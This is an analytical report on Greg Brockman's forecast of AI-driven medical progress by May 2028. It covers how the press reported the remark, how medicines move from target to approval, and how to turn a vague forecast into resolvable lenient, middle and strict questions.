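# Judging Greg Brockman's forecast that AI will deliver medical advances within 12 to 18 months

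## What Brockman said, and how a medicine reaches patients

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 4 November 2026, at the Wall Street Journal's WSJ Tech event, he forecast that AI would bring real progress against disease within the next 12 to 18 months. People can check the forecast because it has a time limit. The 12-month mark falls on 4 November 2027, and the window closes on 4 May 2028. Checking it also requires deciding which events would count and knowing something about how a medicine gets from a laboratory to a patient.

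### The remark

Jornal 24 Horas' *IA poderá 'tornar a morte uma escolha', prevê cofundador da OpenAI* (2026), a Brazilian reprint of an article from the technology site TecMundo, gives the date of the event. The press took Brockman's wording from a short clip that Fireside Alpha, an account on X, posted on 5 November with a partial transcript. Neto's *E se a morte passasse a ser uma escolha?* (2026), written for a Portuguese technology site, reproduces the fullest version. It has seven sentences, which the post sets out as three separate quotations, so words may be missing between them. None of the reports cites a full recording or a transcript from the Journal, or gives the question Brockman was answering. Judging by the URL that Neto links to, the Journal's own article led with OpenAI's rough first half of the year and a later takeoff in coding, so health may have been a side topic that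 day.

Brockman began with biology and suffering, mentioned "death becoming a choice", and said "All of this is possible." He conceded that cures for diseases had become "a trope in this field", then predicted that within 12 to 18 months people would see "real delivery and real significant strides and impacts" in biology, health and the curing of diseases. He cautioned that "it's gonna take time to really deliver on the full impacts" because of the nature of the field. To explain his optimism, he said that OpenAI has models that are solving unsolved problems and that it needs to apply them to the life sciences.

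The line about death has no date, and Brockman said only that the outcome was possible. Nothing that happens by May 2028 could show him wrong about it, so it can't be scored. The dated claim can fail, but it is vague. He named no disease or medicine, gave no number of patients, and did not say whether the AI had to be OpenAI's. "Strides" in the curing of diseases could fall well short of a cure. The hedge also protects him if most diseases are still with us in 2028. But the phrase "real delivery" makes the claim more demanding. Brockman contrasted it with the trope of promising cures and not producing them, and another round of promising announcements would fit badly with that.

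Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had already made the same complaint. In a post on X, which the British weekly The New World reported in August 2026, he wrote that saying AI will cure cancer was by now "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people thought it deceptive. He thought that actually curing cancer was what would win back trust, and he counted his own company among those that had not yet delivered. Brockman's audience had heard the promise many times, and he said that this time they would see results.

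### What the press made of it

Much of the coverage was stronger than the remark. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) adds in its headline that Brockman "predicts major medical breakthroughs within 18 months", and opens by saying he promised "huge medical advancements". Neither "breakthrough" nor "huge" appears in the words TechSpot quotes from him. A Polish article, Spider's Web's *Prezes ChatGPT mówi o długowieczności. "Śmierć stanie się wyborem* (2026), also opens with breakthrough discoveries in medicine, but later uses the milder "significant discoveries" and translates the quotation fairly.

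Other changes are harder to spot without the English text. Brockman said the full effects of AI on biology and health would take time, but Jornal 24 Horas applied that caveat to immortality. It also reported him as saying that several AI models were already working on disease and that results might be known soon. In the clip, he said that OpenAI needs to apply its models to biology, which suggests that much of the work lies ahead. The Colombian report, Semana's *Brockman, presidente de OpenAI, sorprendió con declaración inesperada sobre la IA* (2026), stayed close to the 12-to-18-month claim but garbled the other one so that thinking about death becomes a choice, though Brockman's original sentence was also ungrammatical.

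The summary of another Polish article, Telepolis.pl's *Już za momencik będziemy nieśmiertelni, czyli prezes OpenAI odleciał*, distorts the forecast most. In it, Brockman claims that AI will invent a cure for all diseases in about 18 months, and that eternal life will follow in time. He did not say this, and his hedge about the full impacts rules it out. Anyone who scores the forecast from this version in May 2028 will almost certainly mark it false. The word "breakthrough" also distorts the forecast, though less, because it sets a standard that Brockman did not set.

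### What OpenAI's leaders said in the same weeks

Brockman had talked about medicine shortly before WSJ Tech, on *No Priors*, a podcast hosted by the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil. CEOInterviews.AI's *Greg Brockman*, a page that collects his interviews, already listed the episode on 21 October. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁布罗克曼：AI正成为人类攻克疾病的新变量* (2026), paraphrases the medical part. Brockman argued that treatments already exist for some diseases, but the research on them is scattered across so many papers that patients and doctors do not find it in time. He thought an AI that could recognise a patient's condition and retrieve the matching research would bring existing treatments to more people, and that this could have a practical effect in the near term. According to the summary that 凤凰网 published with the article, he also stressed that a new drug still has to go through safety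 assessment and clinical trials, and that AI's present role is mainly to assist research and find information.

This is the best clue to what he may have had in mind at WSJ Tech. Better matching between patients and known treatments is much easier to achieve in 18 months than new medicines. But the clue is not conclusive, because he did not repeat the point in the clip, and people would not usually call a better literature search "curing of diseases".

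Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more cautious about new medicines. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026) reported that, in an October 2026 interview with Matthew Berman, he hoped AI could identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within the next couple of years. Testing and review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would then take more time. He thought this process could improve without losing the protection of safety tests.

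Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped that a medicine's development would start within a couple of years, which means by late 2028 if counted from October 2026. Brockman, its president, expected "real delivery" by spring 2028, about five months earlier. The two statements are compatible if Brockman meant laboratory results or wider use of existing treatments. If he meant that patients would be taking a new medicine from OpenAI's work for a major disease, he was much more optimistic than Altman. Altman's statement is available only in paraphrase, and he spoke of a hope, so the comparison is tentative.

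Both men reasoned from mathematics. OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by finding a counterexample, and on *No Priors* Brockman described their solutions to nearly 400 other old problems. Altman expected similar methods to produce knowledge in biology, materials science and energy. The inference is reasonable for coming up with medical ideas. It is weaker for the rest of medicine, because mathematicians can check a proof on paper or by computer, but researchers can find out whether a medicine helps people only by giving it to people and observing the results. In a policy paper on drug development, OpenAI itself describes biomedical discovery as slowing down, with development costs doubling roughly every nine years.

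### From target to patient

Work on a new medicine usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body that the medicine will act on. Most targets are proteins. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, the target is unusually clear. In nearly all patients, two chromosomes have exchanged pieces, and the altered gene produces an abnormal protein, BCR-ABL, which keeps white blood cells multiplying. A drug that blocks the protein should stop the multiplication. For most diseases, the choice of target is much less certain. Researchers may find that sick people have too much of a protein, but the excess may be a result of the illness rather than a cause. In that case, a drug against the protein will fail however well it is designed.

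Once chemists have a target, they look for a compound that acts on it. They screen large collections of molecules or design new ones on a computer, then test the most promising in cells. Most are too weak, break down too fast in the body, or also act on other proteins. The chemists change the structure and test again, often for many rounds, until one compound justifies the cost of formal safety studies. That compound is called the candidate. For BCR-ABL it was imatinib, which Novartis later sold as Gleevec. If Altman uses the word in its ordinary sense, the candidate treatment he hopes for is a compound at this stage, which no patient has taken yet.

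Researchers next test the candidate in animals, typically a rodent and one other species, such as dogs, at doses high enough to show which organs it harms. They use the results to work out a safe starting dose for people. Tests in animals with an imitation of the disease can also hint at a benefit, though many treatments that work in mice do nothing for humans. The developer must also show that it can manufacture the compound to a consistent quality. In the United States, it then submits all this to the FDA, an ethics board reviews the plan, and human trials can begin unless the agency objects.

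Phase 1 mainly tests safety. Doctors give the medicine to a small group of people, the first of them at a low dose, and raise the dose step by step while watching for side effects. The participants are often healthy volunteers, in which case the trial can't show whether the medicine works against a disease. Many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people, so Phase 1 cancer trials enrol patients and sometimes do show an effect. In imatinib's first trial, a famous example, blood counts returned to normal in nearly all the patients on the higher doses. Such results are very rare in Phase 1, and a good result normally means only that the medicine is safe enough to continue testing.

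In Phase 2, a larger group of patients with the disease take the medicine, and researchers look for the first signs of benefit and settle on a dose. This is often the first test in humans of whether the drug's target was the right one. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, the chemist David Pearlman (2026) compares Phase 2 to a one-lane toll booth, where more and faster cars do not help. He argues that AI that produces more candidates will likewise fail to produce more medicines while Phase 2 stays as it is. He draws on Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who believes in AI for biology but expects an abundance of candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problem. Under this argument, AI could still help by picking better targets, because a larger share of candidates would then get through. But the argument is a reason not to treat a long list of AI-designed candidates as a list of coming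 medicines.

Phase 3 is a large controlled trial meant to establish the medicine's benefit. Investigators randomly assign patients to receive either the new medicine or a comparison, which is the existing treatment or a placebo (a dummy with no active ingredient). Some patients recover without help, so the trial needs the comparison group to show how many would have improved without the new medicine. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who has which, because some patients feel better when they expect to. The investigators also choose the main measure of success, such as survival or the number of heart attacks, before they start. A researcher who can choose it afterwards will nearly always find one that looks good.

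If the results hold up, the developer applies for approval, a regulator's permission to sell the medicine for a stated use. The regulator reviews the trial data, inspects the manufacturing, and weighs the benefit against the harm. For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval on earlier evidence, such as shrinking tumours in Phase 2, on condition that the developer confirms the benefit afterwards. Imatinib reached the American market this way in 2001, before its Phase 3 results were available. An unfinished Phase 3 trial therefore makes approval less likely but doesn't rule it out.

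After a medicine is approved, doctors still have to prescribe it, and insurers or health services have to pay for it, before it can affect patients' health. Side effects too rare to show up in a trial may appear once many more people take it, and regulators sometimes withdraw a medicine for that reason.

Repurposing, the use of an existing medicine for a disease it was not approved to treat, avoids much of this path. Factories already make the medicine, and doctors know its common side effects. In the United States, a doctor may prescribe an approved medicine for another disease on their own judgement. The treatments buried in the literature that Brockman described on *No Priors* could reach a patient this way within days of someone finding them. But a paper that reports success in a handful of patients has the weaknesses that Phase 3 trials are designed to remove, so the only way to know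 whether a repurposed medicine helps is still to run a trial.

### Cure and treatment

A cure is lasting freedom from a disease without further treatment. Most medicines don't achieve that. Insulin keeps people with type 1 diabetes alive, but they need it for life. HIV drugs suppress the virus only while the patient takes them, whereas a course of tablets clears hepatitis C from most patients for good. Only the hepatitis C tablets are a cure, but both treatments changed medicine enormously. Vaccines prevent disease, and those against 14 pathogens have saved 154 million lives over the past 50 years, according to OpenAI's policy paper. A new vaccine would clearly count as an impact on health in Brockman's sense, but not as a cure.

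Doctors can confirm a cure only by waiting. Imatinib turned a deadly leukaemia into a condition that most patients live with, but for years nobody could say whether it had cured any of them, because they all kept taking it. When researchers had some patients stop under close monitoring, the leukaemia came back in many of them, but not all. With other cancers, doctors may report no evidence of disease after treatment ends, meaning that scans and tests find no tumour, but cells too few to detect may remain and grow again.

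A case that OpenAI has presented at its own Forum shows how easily the two are confused. Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, has osteosarcoma, a rare and aggressive bone cancer. After standard options became limited, he worked with the geneticist Jacob Stern on his own treatment plan, and they used AI to help analyse extensive tests of the tumour, including DNA and RNA sequencing. He currently has no evidence of disease, which is excellent news for him, and a headline writer might well call it a cure. But he is one patient, his follow-up is not over, and he had so many tests and treatments that it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

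The FDA approves a medicine for a stated use, such as treating adults with a certain leukaemia, but does not certify it as a cure. Someone else has to judge whether it is one from how patients fare after they stop treatment, and has to decide beforehand how much follow-up is enough.

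## Turning the remark into questions that can be answered

Brockman's forecast has a deadline, but he did not say what event would fulfill it. Suppose an AI-designed compound kills cancer cells in a dish in 2027, but no patient has taken it by the following May. Brockman's wording would allow OpenAI to call that a significant stride and a critic to call it one more promise. To score the forecast, someone has to replace that wording with yes-or-no questions before the results come in.

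### Why a vague forecast can't be scored

The classic example is an American intelligence estimate from March 1951, which concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write it, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and that the official had taken it to mean much less. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

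The attack never came, so a board member who had 20% in mind had judged better than one who had 80% in mind. But both had agreed to the same sentence, so readers couldn't learn from it whom to trust next time. Kent proposed a table that matched phrases to numbers, with "almost certain" at about 93% and "probable" at about 75%. Many colleagues ignored it or laughed, and he gave up on having it printed in every estimate. He also complained of wording that sounds definite but frees its author from responsibility. Nothing suggests that Brockman, who was talking on a stage, chose "strides" to avoid responsibility, but the word could have that effect.

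Brockman's remark is vaguer about how much progress to expect than about how likely it is. "You're gonna see" sounds nearly certain, but "significant strides" could mean almost anything. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which people largely agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many other phrases. It also separates words of probability from words such as "few" and "several", which express a quantity imprecisely. "Significant" is imprecise in the same way, so a 70% chance of significant strides is as hard to score as a promise of them.

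Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, has rules meant to prevent this. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, devised by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The question's writer imagines handing it to someone who can see the future. If that person could not say definitely whether the event happened, the question needs more work. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would first have to know what "decline" means. The guidelines suggest breaking such a theme into narrower questions, such as whether, by a certain year, the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies. Brockman's forecast also fails the test and can be broken up in the same way.

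Forecasts about AI often have this defect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-wrote, notes that public debates about AI rarely produce precise forecasts that could turn out false. The panel, known as LEAP, collects such forecasts every month from 339 experts.

Wording that looks precise can still cause problems. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell meat grown from animal cells. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter. A clear rule can also test the wrong thing. The same paper describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile before a deadline. North Korea did, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the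 US Department of Defense, which never came.

Even careful rules can leave much to judgement, as a case closer to medicine shows. On Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users write, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. One question, *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system pass*, was about success in Phase 1 by the end of 2025. It had six detailed criteria, one of which was that the drug must complete the trial. The best contender was GB-0895, an asthma medicine that Generate:Biomedicines had engineered with AI. Its early results were good enough for the company to go straight to Phase 3, but a trader pointed out that the Phase 1 trial would not formally end until May 2027. By the letter of the rules, the answer was "no", but the question's author resolved it as "yes" anyway. He conceded that passing Phase 1 "technically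 didn't happen", but thought the drug had done enough. Most of the traders who commented agreed with him.

### Choices to make in advance

The end date is the easiest choice. TechSpot quotes Brockman as saying "over the next 12 months, 18 months", which gives two possible deadlines. The later one is fairer, because a speaker who gives a range has not promised the earlier date. The deadline is therefore 4 May 2028, at midnight Coordinated Universal Time. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires calendar dates, since someone who reads "the next 18 months" a year later may not know when the period began. The situation on 4 November 2027, the 12-month mark, is also worth recording, but it does not decide the answer.

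Deciding whose AI counts is harder. Brockman explained his optimism by citing OpenAI's models and the need to apply them to the life sciences, which favours counting only OpenAI's work. But he also described cures as a trope "in this field" and told his audience what they would see, which suggests a forecast about the whole field. An ordinary listener would accept a medicine from another company's AI as fulfilling it. This report therefore counts AI from any developer, but the record should show separately whether any of the successes came from OpenAI. Otherwise people could treat credit for Brockman's forecast about the whole field as praise for his company.

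The questions also need a standard for how much the AI must have done. In LEAP's *Wave 2* survey (2025), forecasters from the same expert panel disagreed about what made a drug "AI-discovered". Some counted almost any machine learning, and others asked whether old statistical methods should qualify. This report gives its test for attribution later, when it discusses the medicines themselves. Until then, the criteria require only that AI made a documented and substantial contribution.

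"See" could mean that a company announces a result, that researchers publish it, or that patients use it. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a similar example: "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which may be months apart. Brockman's "delivery" rules out a bare announcement and may imply use, but use alone is a poor test. 张's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman：AI已能生成新知识，智能体采用曲线“垂直上升* summarises a podcast interview in which he said that 300 million people a week were already bringing health questions to ChatGPT. If use were enough, the forecast was true before he made it. The criteria below therefore require published evidence of what the AI's contribution achieved.

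A cure for one disease seems enough to meet Brockman's forecast. He said "diseases", but people use that plural without counting, and "strides" in curing diseases does not suggest many cures at once. On Manifold's *Which of the following breakthroughs will Deepmind achieve by 2030?*, a trader raised the same issue about "curing cancer". The author, after asking ChatGPT for help, ruled that curing one kind of cancer would count and that a drug made for a single patient would not. That standard seems right for Brockman too, so the recovery of one patient, Sid Sijbrandij, could not settle the matter even if his cancer never returned.

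Finally, someone other than OpenAI or its critics should decide whether the forecast came true. Metaculus' checklist warns against questions that depend on a public figure saying particular words, because someone under pressure will soften or avoid them. The answer should come from a public document where possible. Steptoe's *Prediction Markets Meet Pharma* describes contracts on medical events at the exchange Kalshi. Each depends on a document or measure named in advance, such as an FDA approval letter or a trial's registered main measure of success, and the rules for interpreting it are fixed before trading starts.

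Judges will have to decide whether AI did enough and whether a treatment is a cure, because no document will settle either point. Three would be enough: a specialist in the disease, a trial statistician, and someone experienced in resolving forecasts, none of them with money in the companies involved. They should accept the task before the deadline and publish their reasons. Where a rule's wording differs from its intent, as happened with GB-0895, they should follow the wording, because that is what forecasters saw. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and some of these would take longer because the remark is so loose.

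### Seven stages of evidence

News stories use "breakthrough" for anything from a test score to a new medicine, so results need a common scale. The seven stages in this table follow a drug's path from target to patient. A second column covers software that helps with diagnosis or gives medical advice.

| Stage | A medicine | A diagnosis or advice tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computer benchmark | A model predicts how molecules behave, and researchers compare its predictions with known answers | A model answers exam questions or diagnoses written cases |
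| 2. Laboratory result | A compound has the intended effect on cells, tissue or isolated proteins | Does not apply |
| 3. Animal result | The compound works in an animal with the disease or an imitation of it | Does not apply |
| 4. First human dose | A person takes the medicine, normally in Phase 1 | A doctor or patient uses the tool in a real case |
| 5. Controlled trial showing benefit | Patients who take the medicine do better than a comparison group | Patients do better with the tool than a comparison group does without it |
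| 6. Approval | A regulator permits its sale for a stated use | A regulator authorises the tool, where the law requires it |
| 7. Measured gain in patients' health | Illness or deaths fall among people in ordinary care, and researchers can trace the fall to the medicine | The same, traced to the tool |

A medicine's stage is the highest one for which there is public evidence. GB-0895 had entered Phase 3 by the end of 2025, but entry alone leaves a medicine at stage four, because nobody yet knows how the patients will fare against the comparison group. An uncontrolled Phase 2 trial also leaves a medicine at stage four, however encouraging the results. A medicine can also skip a stage, as imatinib did when it reached stage six before stage five.

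Some stages are much further apart than others. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues, much like Pearlman's toll booth argument, that AI may make promising molecules easier to find but does little to shorten the work of proving that they help patients. If so, many more medicines could reach stages two and three without a matching rise in the number that reach stage five.

Diagnosis and advice tools skip stages two and three because they contain no compound to test on cells or animals. A company can release a new model and have patients using it the same day. That makes these tools the quickest way to affect health by May 2028, and also the easiest to overrate. A chatbot that outscores doctors on written cases is at stage one. With 300 million people consulting it, it has reached stage four, and more users would not move it further. Some users will get better advice than they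 would have found elsewhere and some will get worse, and only a comparison can show which effect is larger. The comparison has to measure health, because a tool may find more tumours without anyone living longer, if the extra tumours would never have caused trouble or if treatment comes too late to matter.

Approval is also a less reliable marker for software. Regulators treat some diagnostic programs as medical devices, but a chatbot that offers general information may need no permission. A tool can therefore go straight from stage five to stage seven.

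Stage seven is what most people would hope for from AI in medicine. A LEAP survey from June and July 2026 gives a possible example. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, about 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progressed slowly, and 500,000 if it progressed rapidly. Many of the forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce these deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep them high. Their reasoning applies to other stage-seven claims, since a medicine can work and still not reach the people who need it.

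### The lenient reading

Each of the three readings covers events that happen and become public between 4 November 2026 and 4 May 2028. The judges may use later documents to clarify what happened, but not to add new results. AI from any developer counts under all three readings.

The lenient question is whether researchers using AI will publish a new laboratory result that bears on the treatment, prevention or diagnosis of a named human disease. The evidence must reach stage two. A compound that works on diseased cells would count, as would a new target confirmed by experiments in cells. The judges accept a journal article or a preprint (a paper released before other scientists have reviewed it) if it describes the methods, the data and what the AI did. A press release, podcast or benchmark score is not enough.

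Some cases are borderline. A result in animals counts, since it is further along the scale. AI did not contribute enough if it only wrote the paper or tidied the data. A paper that its authors retract before the deadline no longer counts, and the judges decide whether to count one that another laboratory fails to reproduce. A purely diagnostic tool can't have a stage-two result, so it meets the lenient reading once a study of its use with real patients is published.

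Suppose that in March 2027 a university group posts a preprint reporting that an OpenAI model picked out 20 compounds to test against drug-resistant tuberculosis, and that three of them killed the bacteria in a dish. The forecast would then be true on the lenient reading, even if all three compounds later proved poisonous to people. If the group had posted only the model's list of 20 compounds, the forecast would not yet be true on that reading.

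### The middle reading

The middle question is whether AI will contribute to a newly proven benefit for patients. A controlled trial must show that patients do better with a medicine or tool than they do without it or with the usual treatment. Investigators must have assigned the patients, or their clinics, at random and registered the main measure of success before they had results. That measure must concern how long patients live or how well they feel and function. A laboratory measurement counts only if regulators already accept it as proof of benefit, as they do with the amount of virus in the blood of people with HIV.

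The benefit also has to be new. It counts if the trial first reports it during the window and no earlier trial had shown the same benefit for that medicine, or for that kind of tool in that disease. A regulator's first approval of a medicine during the window also counts if it is based on a controlled trial, even one reported earlier, because most patients could not get the medicine until then. Accepted sources are a journal article, a preprint, results posted on a public trial registry, or a regulator's own review. If a company announces success without giving the numbers, the judges wait for them.

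The rule about approvals may soon apply to a real case. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) discusses zasocitinib, a medicine from the Japanese company Takeda on which an FDA decision is due in early 2027. Approval would satisfy everything in the middle reading except possibly the part about AI, because people dispute whether AI discovered the drug. The decision was already scheduled when Brockman spoke, so a "yes" based on this approval alone would be weak evidence of his foresight. But an easy forecast can still be true, so the approval should count, with the score adjusted for how easy it was to predict.

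Repurposed medicines count if a new trial shows that they work in the new disease. A case report on one patient does not count, nor does a trial showing only that doctors agreed with the AI more often or worked faster. If the gain is real but smaller than the trial was planned to detect, the judges decide whether it is "significant", meaning large enough for doctors to change what they do.

The middle reading could come true even if AI invents nothing. In a hypothetical trial, a journal reports in October 2027 on 60 clinics that treat heart failure. At 30 of them, chosen at random, an AI model reads each patient's records and suggests changes to treatment, using only medicines that already exist. Over a year, 18% of those patients go into hospital, compared with 24% at the other clinics, and no earlier trial had shown such an effect in heart failure. This is close to what Brockman described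 on *No Priors*. The middle reading would not come true if the journal reported only that cardiologists approved of the suggestions.

### The strict reading

The strict question is whether the regulator of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan or China will approve a cure to which AI contributed substantially. Approvals outside the United States count because Brockman did not limit his forecast to America. The evidence behind the approval must show that at least half of the treated patients stayed free of the disease for a year after treatment ended. A shorter period is enough where specialists already accept one. For hepatitis C, for instance, they count 12 weeks without detectable virus after the last tablet as a cure.

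The regulator's published decision shows whether a treatment was approved, and the trial report shows how patients fared. The judges decide whether the result amounts to a cure. Struct's *Will the FDA approve sepiapterin NDA* reproduces the terms of a prediction-market contract on a single medicine, which list what does not count as approval. Among the exclusions are emergency authorisation, tentative approval and permission to treat individual patients on compassionate grounds. The strict reading adopts those exclusions. An accelerated approval counts if the follow-up is long enough, and so does a new approved use for an old medicine. A vaccine does not count because it is not a cure.

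Suppose the FDA approves an AI-designed pill for a type of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, in January 2028. After a year of treatment, 70% of patients have no detectable cancer, but all of the patients are still taking the pill. The strict reading would still be false, for the same reason that nobody could call imatinib a cure in its early years. It would be true if the patients had taken the pill for six months and most still had no detectable cancer a year after stopping. But they would have had to finish treatment by about the middle of 2026 to leave time for the year of follow-up and about six months of FDA review. So in most cases, a cure that meets the strict reading would already have been in human trials when Brockman spoke.

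### Which reading is fairest

The middle reading fits Brockman's words best. "Delivery" implies that something arrives, and he contrasted it with his field's habit of talking about cures. Both "delivery" and "impacts" on health imply more than a laboratory result. The lenient reading would also make the forecast nearly empty, because AI-designed medicines such as GB-0895 had already gone well past stage two before November 2026.

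However, the strict reading ignores that "strides" toward curing diseases are not yet cures, and that Brockman warned the full effects would take time. It is also hard to reconcile with a policy paper from his own company, OpenAI, which puts the median clinical development of an innovative drug at 8.3 years and the whole path from research to approval at 12 to 15. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) noted in July that AI had not yet discovered any FDA-approved drug, let alone a cure.

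The strongest objection to the middle reading is that it is too strict. Brockman spoke of impacts on "biology, health, and curing of diseases", listing biology first. A deep discovery about how cells age would be a significant impact on biology even if no patient benefited for ten years. His reason for optimism also supports the lenient reading, since a model that solves unsolved problems will produce knowledge before it produces treatments. EconoTimes had reported two weeks earlier that Altman hoped only for a candidate within a couple of years, which is also consistent with that reading. On this view, "delivery" was rhetorical, and OpenAI's leaders actually believed the lenient version.

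That argument may well describe what Brockman had in mind, but it is weaker as an account of what he said. He joined biology, health and curing with "and", so progress in biology alone would leave two of the three unmet. There is also a good argument for the strict reading. He began the sentence with "having cures for diseases" and then promised "real delivery", so grammatically he promised cures. But he softened this to strides and impacts in the same sentence, and it would be harsh to hold him to the first half only. The middle reading should therefore decide whether the forecast was right, with the other two reported beside it. If only the lenient reading comes true, the verdict is that AI made progress in biology but Brockman's forecast failed.

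### Public questions on similar events

Forecasters have already estimated the probability of several related events. The estimates below are dated, and most come from before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so they show what forecasters thought at the time and should not be used as current probabilities.

Manifold's market *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure* is close to the strict reading. Before the end of the decade, the FDA must approve a complete cure that works in more than half of patients, for an illness that affects at least a million people and had no earlier cure. The drug company must credit AI with key steps in the discovery or the treatment. The price was 55% in December 2025. That is very high for such a demanding event, but the deadline is 20 months after Brockman's, and bets by 113 people using play money are weak evidence for a probability.

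Manifold's *Will we get a cure for cancer before 2028?* has a deadline closer to Brockman's, but its criteria are stricter than its title suggests. It resolves "yes" only if, in at least four of nine named countries, 95% of people with cancer are alive and free of it 18 months after diagnosis. A cure for leukaemia alone would not be enough, though most people would call it a cure for a cancer. To meet the deadline, the patients counted must have been diagnosed by the middle of 2026, so a treatment discovered after Brockman spoke could hardly affect the result. The market's probability of "yes" was 7% in June 2025.

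An older question from Metaculus (2018), which does not depend on AI, asks when doctors will have a breakthrough against the cancers that are hardest to treat. In December 2024, the median forecast was June 2031. Forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of a breakthrough before late September 2027, which falls inside Brockman's window.

Approval of any AI-designed medicine is a lower bar than approval of a cure. Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* stood at 14% in July 2025, and no such approval came. It required AI to have done a significant portion of the design, which leaves most of the dispute over what counts unsettled. Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, which covers approvals up to December 2030, has a much tighter definition that excludes a medicine if AI found only the target and did not shape the molecule. That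 medicine could still count under the middle reading, because finding the correct target may be the more valuable contribution.

Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site connected with Tetlock's work, has also run questions about earlier steps. One concerned novel drug candidates from the AI company Insilico, and a compound counted only if an announcement stated that Insilico's AI platforms had identified it. The site closed that question in October 2025 with the answer zero. A 2026 question (Good Judgment Open, 2026) covered first filings to begin human trials by Insilico and three other AI drug companies. These filings fall between stages three and four, so even many of them would not be evidence for or against the middle reading.

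The LEAP survey of August and September 2025 measured share of sales instead. Its 277 experts expected AI-discovered medicines to bring in 1.6% of the sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Forecasters with outstanding records expected 45% in 2040. The experts also gave AI a 10% chance of solving or helping to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2027, and OpenAI's agents solved one, about fluid flow, in 2026. The panel may also have underestimated AI in medicine. But the experts who were doubtful about medicine mainly cited the time that trials and approvals take, which the mathematical result does not shorten.

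## What medicine can finish by May 2028

Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, estimate that a new medicine takes about 14 years from idea to launch, including 8 to 10 years between the first human study and approval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), which announced a model for drug research, gives 10 to 15 years from the discovery of a target to US approval. Brockman's window is a year and a half, so almost any new medicine that reaches patients by the end of it must have been far along in development when he spoke.

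### How long each step takes

The most detailed figures for human trials come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), in which the trade association BIO and two data companies followed nearly 10,000 drug programmes. The laboratory work before trials typically takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a review of the field. Formal safety studies in animals usually add about a year.

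| Step | Typical length | Share that succeed | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 4–5 years | No reliable figure | Laboratory work |
| Animal safety studies | About 1 year | No reliable figure | Dosing time and manufacturing |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Raising the dose step by step |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Enrolment, and whether the target was right |
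| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Enrolment and follow-up |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | The regulator's timetable |

Multiplying the four success rates gives a medicine entering Phase 1 about an 8% chance of approval. Cancer drugs do worse, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that fewer than 5% get through all three phases, after an average of 10.8 years.

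The lengths in the table include the waiting time between trials, and newer data suggest that the total is not falling. Clinical development took 10 years for the medicines that completed it in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The gaps between trials accounted for about 17 months in the previous year's data, Drug Store News reported. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), the study behind the 10-year figure, reports that those gaps then grew by three months.

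The time it takes to enrol enough patients in a trial is a particular problem for Brockman's forecast. Enrolment took an average of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9. At that pace, a trial that began enrolling on the day of his remark would sign up its last patient in the middle of March 2028. That would leave seven weeks before the forecast's May 2028 deadline to treat that patient, record the outcome and publish the results.

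### What AI can speed up

AI has saved the most time at the start of drug development. Insilico used it to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a compound against that target. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts that work at about 18 months, so AI saved around three years. The compound entered Phase 1 in 2021, and the FDA had not approved it by July 2026.

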